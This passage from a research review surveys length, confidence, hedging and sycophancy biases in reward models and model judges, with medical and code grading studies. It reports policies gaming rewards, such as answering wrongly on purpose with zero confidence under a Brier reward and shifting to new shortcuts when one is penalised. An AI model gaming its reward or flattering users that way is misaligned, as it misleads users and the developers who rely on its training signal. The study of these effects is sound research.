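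A preference for longer answers can account for much of what a reward model seems to have learned. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains from training with the reward models of the time. In the paper's sample of 33 reward models, the rank correlation between reward and length had an average strength of 0.29.

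### Subtracting the reward expected at each length

In the invented paracetamol example, the short, correct answer had a reward of 2.2 and the 440-word answer recommending 8 grams had 2.7. Suppose the same reward model scores thousands of other answers, with an average of 1.2 for those of about 40 words and 3.2 for those of about 440 words. The short answer is then 1.0 above the average for its length, and the long one is 0.5 below. Subtracting the averages gives the short answer a lead of 1.5, which is the full difference in quality.

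Huang and colleagues' method does this for any pair of answers with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$:

$$\text{corrected lead} = (r_1 - r_2) - \big(\hat{r}(L_1) - \hat{r}(L_2)\big)$$

Here $\hat{r}(L)$ is the reward expected at length $L$. The simplest estimate is the average reward of all answers within a set distance of that length. A wide window blurs real differences between lengths, though, and a narrow one may contain too few answers. The main version therefore uses locally weighted regression, which works as follows for each answer:

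1. Take a fixed fraction of all the scored answers, choosing those closest in length.
2. Weight each of these neighbours by $(1 - (d/D)^3)^3$, where $d$ is its difference in length and $D$ is the largest such difference in the group.
3. Fit a straight line to the neighbours' rewards and lengths using those weights, and read off its value at the answer's own length.
4. Once every answer has a fitted value, give less weight to answers whose rewards are far from theirs, and fit the lines again. Repeat this a few times.
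5. Subtract the final fitted value from the reward.

The method needs no new labels or training, and it can correct 300,000 rewards in 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues tested it with reward models from the August 2024 leaderboard on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points when they subtracted a fixed penalty per character before running the regression, and by about 2.9 points with the regression alone.

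Some of that gain probably comes from the benchmark. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its hardest chat questions, so almost any correction that favours shorter answers raises the score. Accuracy was highest when Huang and colleagues made the correction 1.4 times as strong as needed to remove the correlation with length.

The results from training are more persuasive. Huang and colleagues used corrected rewards to choose the preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimisation. Compared with training on the original rewards, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from about 41% to 51% for Llama-3-8B and from 63% to 70% for Gemma-2-9B, and made the models' answers 15% to 24% shorter.

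### When subtraction goes too far

The regression assumes that longer answers are no better or worse on average. If they are better, some of their higher average reward reflects quality, and the method subtracts that too.

Suppose 440-word answers really are 0.8 better than 40-word ones on average, raising their average reward from 3.2 to 4.0. A correct 440-word answer with a quality of 2.5 would earn a reward of 4.7, or 0.7 after subtracting that average. The short answer, with a quality of 2.0, would still score 1.0 and wrongly win. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and let users weaken the correction, but users then have to know how strongly quality should depend on length.

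*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows how much accuracy can be lost. It uses RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the plainer style in the hard ones. The table gives the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
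| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Shinoda and colleagues' method | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression raised accuracy by 30 points on the hard pairs and lowered it by 29 on the easy ones. Overall accuracy did not change, because the regression replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds the neurons whose activity tracks length, bold text and similar features, then fixes their activity at its median. It avoided the trade-off but had very little effect on this reward model.

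They give an example much like the paracetamol one, with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour. One is long, neatly formatted and wrong, with an invented "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. FsfairX scored the wrong answer at -3.0312 and the right one at -3.0468. Fixing the neurons reversed the order, but the original lead was tiny. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it gives the wrong answer only a 50.4% chance of winning.

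Another approach is to let the importance of length depend on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) built a reward model with three outputs: a quality score $q$, a length score $l$, and a weight $w$ that depends only on the question $x$. The reward for an answer $y$ is

$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x)\,l(x, y)$$

Training pushes $l$ to follow the answer's length and $q$ to be unrelated to it. Bu and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary reward model and with two earlier corrections that treat all questions alike.

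| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% |
| Training data balanced by length | 59.1% | 44% | 37% |
| Length score learned separately, then discarded | 57.9% | 45% | 39% |
| Weight set by the question | 63.2% | 30% | 47% |

Both uniform corrections lowered the reward model's overall accuracy, while the adaptive one raised it by one point. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so the two groups aren't independent evidence of which questions need a long answer.

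They then trained a policy with each reward model. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive version's answers 37% of the time and the ordinary version's 28% of the time, although the adaptive version's were shorter. Both uniform corrections lost more comparisons than they won.

### A preference for high stated confidence

Confidence is harder to measure than length because it is spread through an answer's wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) made it measurable with numerical scores. They added an instruction to the RewardBench pairs to end each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then gave the existing answers random scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

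A good reward model should prefer a high confidence score on the better answer and a low one on the worse answer. The percentages in the table are calculated from Leng and colleagues' counts.

| Reward model | Chose the worse answer, no scores | Chose the worse answer when it had the high score and the better one the low score | Preferred the high score on the better answer | Preferred the high score on the worse answer |
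|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8% | 59% | 97% | 87% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 25% | 36% | 60% | 59% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 17% | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| The same Llama-3 model after retraining | 18% | 31% | 64% | 38% |

Adding one number at the end raised the rate at which ArmoRM chose the worse answer from 8% to 59%. Some of RewardBench's worse answers are not factually wrong and might deserve a high score, but that can hardly explain a preference of 87% or 94%. A bare number is an unusual way to express doubt, so the effect may differ in size for words such as "probably".

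The last row shows the result of Leng and colleagues' first remedy, PPO-M. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard reinforcement learning method, and PPO-M retrains the reward model before PPO begins. Each preferred answer $y_c$ and each rejected answer $y_r$ appears once with a high score $h$ and once with a low score $l$, and the training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)) + \log \sigma(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h))\big]$$

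where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the reward model favours high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

Their other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward $\hat{r}$ for the remaining text, and compares that with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent rewards. The policy receives

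$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence therefore raises the reward of an above-average answer and lowers the reward of a below-average one.

Both remedies rely on the original preferences or rewards to determine which answers are good. In the paracetamol example, suppose the running average is 2.45, and the dangerous answer states 99% confidence while the correct one states 80%. PPO-C would raise the dangerous answer's reward from 2.7 to 2.95 and lower the correct one's from 2.2 to 2.05, which widens the dangerous answer's lead. The adjustment is also linear in $s$, so a policy whose expected reward is above average maximises its adjusted reward by stating 100% confidence.

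Leng and colleagues report calibration error, which they calculate by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B when it reasoned step by step.

| Test | Ordinary PPO: error, accuracy | PPO-M: error, accuracy | PPO-C: error, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 25.7, 73.9% | 19.1, 77.0% | 15.5, 76.4% |
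| Science exams (SciQ) | 8.6, 87.9% | 3.9, 87.7% | 1.8, 86.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.7, 73.6% | 15.6, 73.5% | 11.7, 71.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 47.3, 41.1% | 42.8, 43.7% | 32.9, 46.8% |
| Counting objects | 36.5, 63.4% | 28.6, 70.3% | 25.3, 69.6% |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1, 46.4% | 43.3, 44.2% | 38.0, 43.5% |

Calibration error fell on almost every test, accuracy changed little or rose, and MT-Bench scores barely changed. But the models' stated confidence did not become much more useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence 52% to 65% of the time after PPO-C, depending on the test, and 50% to 68% after ordinary PPO (counting ties as half). Much of the drop in calibration error may therefore come from the models stating lower confidence on all answers.

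The two remedies helped least on the professional questions, which combine medicine with law, accounting and teaching. PPO-M didn't reduce the error there, and both remedies lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A version for direct preference optimisation did better on the same questions with Mistral-7B, reducing the error from 49.5 to 29.2, although ordinary training on the same extra data had already reduced it to 36.8.

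### Rewards that make honesty pay

When an answer key exists, the reward can compare stated confidence with correctness. The Brier score does this, but a policy can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with this reward in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), and the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

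Adding a point for a right answer can close the loophole. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $k$ sets the weight of the Brier score, the reward is $1 - k(1 - c)^2$ for a right answer and $-kc^2$ for a wrong one. A policy with a chance $p$ of being right, which states that chance honestly, can expect

$$p - kp(1 - p)$$

With $k = 1$ this is $p^2$, so the policy always gains by trying to answer. With $k = 2$ it is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, and the policy does better by answering wrongly on purpose. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only correctness, accuracy was 21.0% on the hardest questions in a reading test with some source documents removed. It was 20.3% with $k = 1$ and 9.6% with $k = 2$. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. On one maths dataset, however, the model trained with $k = 2$ was as accurate as the others.

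Some rewards without the loophole still produce overconfidence, and others produce underconfidence. The version with $k = 1$ is symmetrical. If the true chance is 70%, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Another reward gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1 - c)$ for a wrong one. With the same true chance, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. A policy that is unsure of its chances should therefore err on the low side under this reward, whereas rewarding correctness alone does not penalise overconfidence.

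The trained models mostly followed this order, with the most overconfidence under the correctness reward and the least under the logarithmic one. A developer who considers false certainty the worse error might choose the logarithmic reward, but it reduced accuracy on the easy questions of another maths dataset from 53% to 33%. Tan and colleagues tested models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, and every reward in their study requires answers to be marked either right or wrong.

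### Which biases persist in recent reward models

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias through their training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether this worked in five reward models, four of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each GSM8K problem, a Llama model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a longer version of the correct one (477 words).

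A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose. The oldest of the five reward models barely distinguished correct from incorrect solutions at normal lengths, but chose the correct solution far more often when it was verbose. Several of the newer models chose it less often when it was verbose, and this reversal led some to choose a concise incorrect solution over a verbose correct one. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar reversal in model judges.

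The reward models were still biased against hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also favoured answers that agreed with the user, even on questions they could otherwise get right. When the user suggested a wrong answer, they preferred it 24% to 63% of the time.

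Fein and colleagues' correction works on the hidden state from which the reward model calculates its score. They average the hidden states of answers with a feature, such as a hedge, and subtract the average for the same answers without it. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$. For each new answer, they remove the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along that direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

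Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. Xu and colleagues used similar directions to control the scores of model judges, whereas here the aim is to remove one from a reward model.

The correction narrowed the length gaps on GSM8K and reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. Each corrected reward model gave higher scores to direct answers on questions it could rank correctly and to hedged answers on questions it got wrong. Removing the hedging direction left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%, while removing the length direction lowered it to 69.3%.

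The right removal strength varied by model. In a separate test with stated confidence of low, medium or high, complete removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model's confidence preferences apparently already contained useful information, and the correction removed some of it. The method also failed on agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

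### When one bias replaces another

Each of these corrections targets one feature of an answer, but features tend to occur together. Hedging adds words, for example, so a length penalty also discourages it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, argues that removing one shortcut can push a policy towards another that still earns reward.

To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and one of the reward models from the earlier study, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

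| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same with the penalty, so a developer who checked only that test and the answer length would have concluded that the correction had worked.

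The experiment shows less clearly why accuracy fell. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so more confident wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shorter answers may also have given the model less text in which to work out the facts.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the score uses the answers' true quality. Their proof applies one reward model and one correction to four starting policies. The test scores are identical in all four cases, but training improves the first policy without adding a bias, improves the second but adds a new bias, replaces one bias with another in the third, and makes the fourth policy's answers worse. A developer therefore has to compare answers from policies trained with and without the correction, and measure other features as well as the one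 the correction targets. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and agreement with the user.

They applied part of this test to Huang and colleagues' regression by using five reward models to select the best of many answers. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same question, however, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the regression, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected maths answers fell by 3.6 points.

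This is probably because the regression pools every question. Some questions get longer answers and higher rewards than others, and the regression removes that pattern too. Selection, like GRPO, compares only answers to the same question, so a correction that looks right across all questions can be wrong for answers to a single question. The hidden-state method did better in the same test, improving length-controlled win rates with four of the five reward models, although Lamparth and Fein helped to develop it.

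Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. The corrections may still have worked. Twelve of the papers found better answers after training, but they did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias.

### Little evidence from medicine or code

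None of these results is specific to written medical advice. The closest are from Leng and colleagues' professional questions, but those are multiple-choice, and the published scores combine medicine with three other subjects. Code appears only as part of broader benchmarks and training data, including the pairs that Leng and colleagues used to retrain their reward models.

The corrections may well behave differently in medicine and coding. Longer medical answers often contain warnings that a patient needs, so the regression's assumption that quality is unrelated to length is especially doubtful in medicine. Bu and colleagues' adaptive weight seems a better fit, since a question about a dose needs a line or two and a discharge plan may need a page. In code, a direction built from phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" might not capture the confidence in a comment that a function handles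 every case.

Bias substitution would matter most in medicine, where a length penalty could remove a hedge such as the advice to check with a pharmacist. Researchers could repeat the GRPO experiment on medical questions with known answers and count wrong doses and missing warnings before and after adding the penalty.

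## Grading against references, tests and expert scores

Reference-grounded grading gives the judge model an outside source to check each answer against. The source can supply facts that the model lacks, which a correction for length or confidence cannot do. For example, a judge model whose training didn't cover the paracetamol limit can still mark down an answer of 8 grams if its instructions include an expert's answer of 4 grams.

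How well these grading methods work depends on what the grader still has to decide. When code is graded with tests, the grader has nothing left to decide about the cases the tests cover. When the reference is an expert's written answer, a model must still judge whether another answer means the same thing. A model trained to imitate experts' scores has to judge the whole answer, and it learns the experts' habits as well as their knowledge.

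### What a test suite settles

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares its output with the correct output. The table shows how the faulty median function does on four inputs.

| Input | Right result | Faulty function's result |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Empty list | Not specified | Error |

The function would pass a suite containing only the first two inputs, but the third exposes the bug. Comments and unused code don't change these results, so a longer or more confident answer doesn't score higher on the tests themselves.

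How reliably the tests grade code depends on the cases they include. Nobody specified what the median of an empty list should be, so a person has to decide whether an error is acceptable. Crupi and colleagues also found gaps in real test suites, as did Farrag.

Other requirements are hard to check by comparing output with a correct answer. Suppose the program uses Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, to read a list that a user types. It would return the right median on every ordinary test, but it would also let a stranger run commands on the server. A security test could catch this if somebody thought to write one. Readability has no correct answer to compare with, so developers leave it to a person or a model judge.

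Adding a model judge to the tests lets length and confidence affect the score again, and how much harm they can do depends on how the two scores are combined. In an invented example, a grader averages the share of tests passed with a judge's score for quality. A program with reassuring comments passes nine of ten tests and gets 0.9 from the judge, for an average of 0.90. A terse program passes all ten and gets 0.6 from the judge, for an average of 0.80, so it ranks below the program that failed a test. If the tests act as a gate instead, any program that fails one scores zero and the judge only ranks the rest. The judge's bias towards comments could still waste a reader's time, but it could not lift a program that fails a test above one that passes them all.

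With a strict gate, eight attempts that all fail earn the same reward, so under GRPO none has an advantage and the policy learns nothing from them. A reward model can still score a near miss above a hopeless attempt, which may be part of why Shum and colleagues' agent learned more from a reward model than from tests alone.

### Matching an answer to an expert's

Few medical questions have answers that a simple program can mark. If the expected answer is "vitamin K", "phylloquinone" is also right and "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague. A model therefore usually decides whether an answer matches the expected one.

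*MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, uses a typical prompt that tells the judge to rate from 1 to 10 how closely an answer agrees with an expert's, relying only on the expert's answer and ignoring length. On one task in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, the judge also receives a reference, but it scores completeness and clarity as well as accuracy, so extra text could still earn points for completeness.

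Judges do not always follow instructions to rely on the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports experiments that replaced the reference with a different answer. Judges graded accurately when the new reference matched what they had learned in training, but tended to grade by that knowledge when it did not. Ignoring a false reference may be sensible in practice, but a judge might also ignore a true one when the reference is most needed, for example if the judge has wrongly learned that 8 grams is safe.

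*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine model judges with ten physicians. Five models each filled in the missing term in 3,800 questions from German medical students' flashcards, producing 19,000 answers. Physicians and judges both received the flashcard's answer as guidance, not as a strict key.

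All ten physicians rated the answers to 200 of the questions. On these, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority 87.8% of the time (kappa 0.69). The average physician agreed with the majority of the other nine 88.3% of the time (kappa 0.71). The weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, had a kappa of 0.33. The best panel of five judges did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Four of the five answering models accepted their own answers more often than judges from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4 points less often. The answers were single words or short terms, so length, layout and hedging can explain hardly any of this. A more likely cause, proposed by Roytburg and colleagues, is that a judge makes the same mistakes when grading as it did when answering. Giving the judge a reference only as guidance may not prevent that.

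Physicians and judges could also decline to rate an answer if they lacked the expertise. The median physician declined 2.7% of ratings on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never declined. Seven of the nine judges declined at most 0.51% of the time, so sending the answers they declined to a physician would lead to almost no reviews. The other two, the smallest models, declined more often, but their rate varied little with difficulty. Philipp and colleagues did not test whether the answers that judges declined to rate were the ones they would have rated incorrectly.

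### Long answers with a reference in view

Single-term answers cannot show whether longer answers still score higher. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) tested longer answers in French. Five small models answered 100 MediQAl questions, and a physician decided whether each of the 500 answers was equivalent to the reference. A second clinician checked ten of these decisions and agreed with nine. The model judges received the same question, reference and answer, and had to answer yes or no.

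The physician accepted only 150 of the answers, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the physician 70% of the time. The judges' overall agreement looks modest beside that. Still, the four larger judges' verdicts correlated better with the physician's (0.38 to 0.45) than the best word-overlap measure did (0.25).

Three of the answering models wrote long answers, averaging 1,600 to 1,900 characters. The other two, which had extra medical training, averaged 121 and 296. The table splits the results by length, using counts calculated from Belmadani and colleagues' published precision and recall. "Right" means the physician accepted the answer.

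| Judge | Agreement with physician | Right answers accepted, long | Right answers accepted, short | Wrong answers accepted, long | Wrong answers accepted, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77% | 32% | 32% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 49% | 32% | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 78% | 59% | 48% | 18% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72% | 80% | 52% | 39% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47% | 100% | 93% | 95% | 49% |
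| Phi-3.5-mini, retrained | 71% | 75% | 34% | 41% | 5% |

Every judge except GPT-5.1 was clearly more likely to accept long answers than short ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. Belmadani and colleagues suggest that both GPT-5.1 and Gemini reject concise answers too readily. Comparing the results by length supports this for Gemini, but GPT-5.1 rejected about two thirds of the right answers in both the short and long groups.

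This result is consistent with judges favouring longer answers even when they have a reference, but it doesn't prove that they do. Different models wrote the long and short answers, and a long wrong answer is more likely to contain part of the reference. The prompt also told judges to accept additional details as long as the answer covered the essential information, so an answer that gives the 4-gram limit and then adds that healthy adults can safely take 8 grams could pass.

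Physicians can also grade long answers generously. For a question about how to perform an indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the voice box, the reference answer named a mirror or a flexible scope. Gemma's long answer described inserting an otoscope, which is for looking into ears, and the physician accepted it. Gemma's answer is abridged in the published version, so the full text may also have mentioned a mirror.

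The Phi model was retrained on 184 labelled examples, some of them paraphrases or swapped answers added for variety. It became much stricter, and its agreement with the physician rose by 24 points. It still accepted 41% of the long wrong answers and 5% of the short ones, so training on expert labels did not remove the difference.

Other GPT-5 models may share GPT-5.1's strictness. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which graded answers about medical images against references, GPT-5 alone rejected 27 answers that two smaller Qwen judges accepted. A human expert agreed with the Qwen judges on 23 of them, so a stronger general model is not necessarily better at matching answers to references.

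### Whether a reference removes the biases

Results on hedging conflict even among judges given a reference, so a reference evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will ignore tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that GPT-4o heavily penalised hedging in the single-answer half of EMBER, where the judges had a reference. Datta and Baitalik's judge also had one, but milder hedges didn't change how it graded single answers.

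None of the studies discussed here isolates how much a reference reduces length bias or confidence bias. A direct test would give one judge the same padded or hedged answers with and without a reference, but neither EMBER nor the French study has a version without one. *RevisEval* (2024) studies how references affect a different bias, towards whichever answer comes first or second. Soumik ran a reference-guided prompt but gives only aggregate results for it, in an appendix. The individual verdicts are public, so somebody may be able to use them to work out the prompt's effect on length bias.

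### Experts who rate answers sentence by sentence

Training a judge on experts' scores makes sense only if those scores measure the right thing. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared after accounting for human ratings of the same answers. The judges apparently favoured length no more than people did. A judge trained on those people's ratings would learn any unjustified preference for length that they had.

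Physicians' ratings can depend heavily on how they are collected. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to real patients' questions. Physicians wrote a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B wrote the rest. The raters sometimes scored the answer as a whole and sometimes individual sentences. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

| Author of the answer | Average length (tokens) | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, by sentence |
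|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Physicians' answers came last when raters scored whole answers and first when they scored one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters confused length and elaboration with correctness, and that scoring single sentences made this confusion less likely.

Length can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4's answers were 18 tokens longer than the physicians' and scored 0.14 higher, while Llama's were 46 tokens longer than GPT-4's but scored only 0.01 higher. Style may matter more, or raters may have marked the physicians down for leaving things out. Every sentence in an answer can be accurate even if the answer omits a vital warning, so scoring by sentence may miss a fault that the other method catches.

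Rating individual sentences also raised the experts' chance-corrected agreement on correctness from 0.74 to 0.90. Their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32, presumably because relevance depends on the whole answer. Scoring every sampled sentence took nearly twice as long as scoring the whole answer, but scoring three sentences per answer gave similar results in about the same time as whole-answer scoring.

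The benefit did not reliably extend to GPT-4o. With sentence-level instructions, its correctness ratings agreed more with the experts' on a three-level scale, but less when a single wrong sentence made the whole answer wrong.

### Training a judge to imitate physicians

The largest test of training a judge to imitate expert scores is *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), by Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to 5,250 entries in seven studies. The entries include answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The researchers then trained a judge, PrecepTron, on a small share of the scores.

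First, they gave existing models the published rubrics and compared the models' scores with the physicians' scores. For the journal and emergency cases in the table, two scores agree if they differ by at most 1 point on a scale from 0 to 5. For the rest, they agree if they differ by at most 10% of the rubric's maximum.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
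|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published journal cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 28% | 68% | 30% | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Management decisions | 84% | 80% | 71% | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Emergency cases | 91% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

On the 19-point rubric, Gemini and the physicians both gave the answers an average of 74%, while GPT-5 gave them 59% and Claude gave them 57%. A 17-point gap between judges could easily reorder a leaderboard. Subtracting a constant from each judge's scores wouldn't correct this, because Claude scored answers 17 points lower than physicians did on the journal cases and 4 points higher on the emergency ones.

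The three frontier judges showed no systematic preference for their own answers on the four tasks where Buckley and colleagues checked, though one task had only six cases. This contrasts with Philipp and colleagues' result and with the large rank biases Ansari and colleagues found. Detailed rubrics may leave judges less room for personal preference than ranking eight answers does.

PrecepTron is Qwen3-32B with a small addition to its weights for each rubric (the journal and emergency cases share one). The training method, low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

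$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, and $A$ and $B$ each have one dimension of 16. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, training learns 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Buckley and colleagues suspect that learning so few numbers, with only a few passes through the data, prevents the model from memorising its examples.

Training used 2 to 46 cases per task. On the 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. That is a large gain from very little data, but the test covered only four other cases, and Gemini still did better without any training. Agreement rose on all five tasks, but chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.68 to 0.60 on the emergency cases.

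The mix of training examples mattered as well as the number. Most answers had high scores, so a judge could often agree with physicians by giving every answer a high score. To discourage this, Buckley and colleagues repeated examples with the rarer low and middle scores during training. Without the repetition, raw agreement on consultation notes hardly changed, but chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

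Changing the prompt did not reliably improve agreement. Showing Qwen five scored examples helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Automatic prompt optimisation lowered agreement on management decisions from 72% to 63%.

PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. This shows that it can stand in for the original physician graders, but not that their scores were correct, since it had learned from those scores. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits each panel's preferences and biases.

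In one journal case, a woman had a racing heart because a hole had formed between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart after a procedure. Given only the first 20 tokens of the case, GPT-5 suggested three ordinary causes of a fast heartbeat. PrecepTron gave this answer 5 out of 5, the score for a list that includes the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call the verdict borderline and suggest that it may reflect how leniently the physicians had graded.

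Rubrics can still reward length. For the journal cases, a list of diagnoses earns full marks if the right one appears anywhere in it. When GPT-5 was given 50 tokens of a case or fewer, it named the right diagnosis first in 12% of cases and somewhere in a list of ten in 42%. Such a list is useful to a doctor, but most of the increase from 12% to 42% comes from naming more diagnoses.

The 19-point rubric mostly rewards reasoning. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points on all four test cases after seeing 50 tokens or fewer, but in three of them its top three diagnoses did not include the correct one. A well-organised argument for the wrong disease can evidently score highly, even when the judge agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another.

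To check whether PrecepTron had learned to reward AI style, Buckley and colleagues retrained it without any AI-written answers and found no sign that it had. They advise anyone using such a judge to test whether it favours longer answers, but they do not report that test for PrecepTron.
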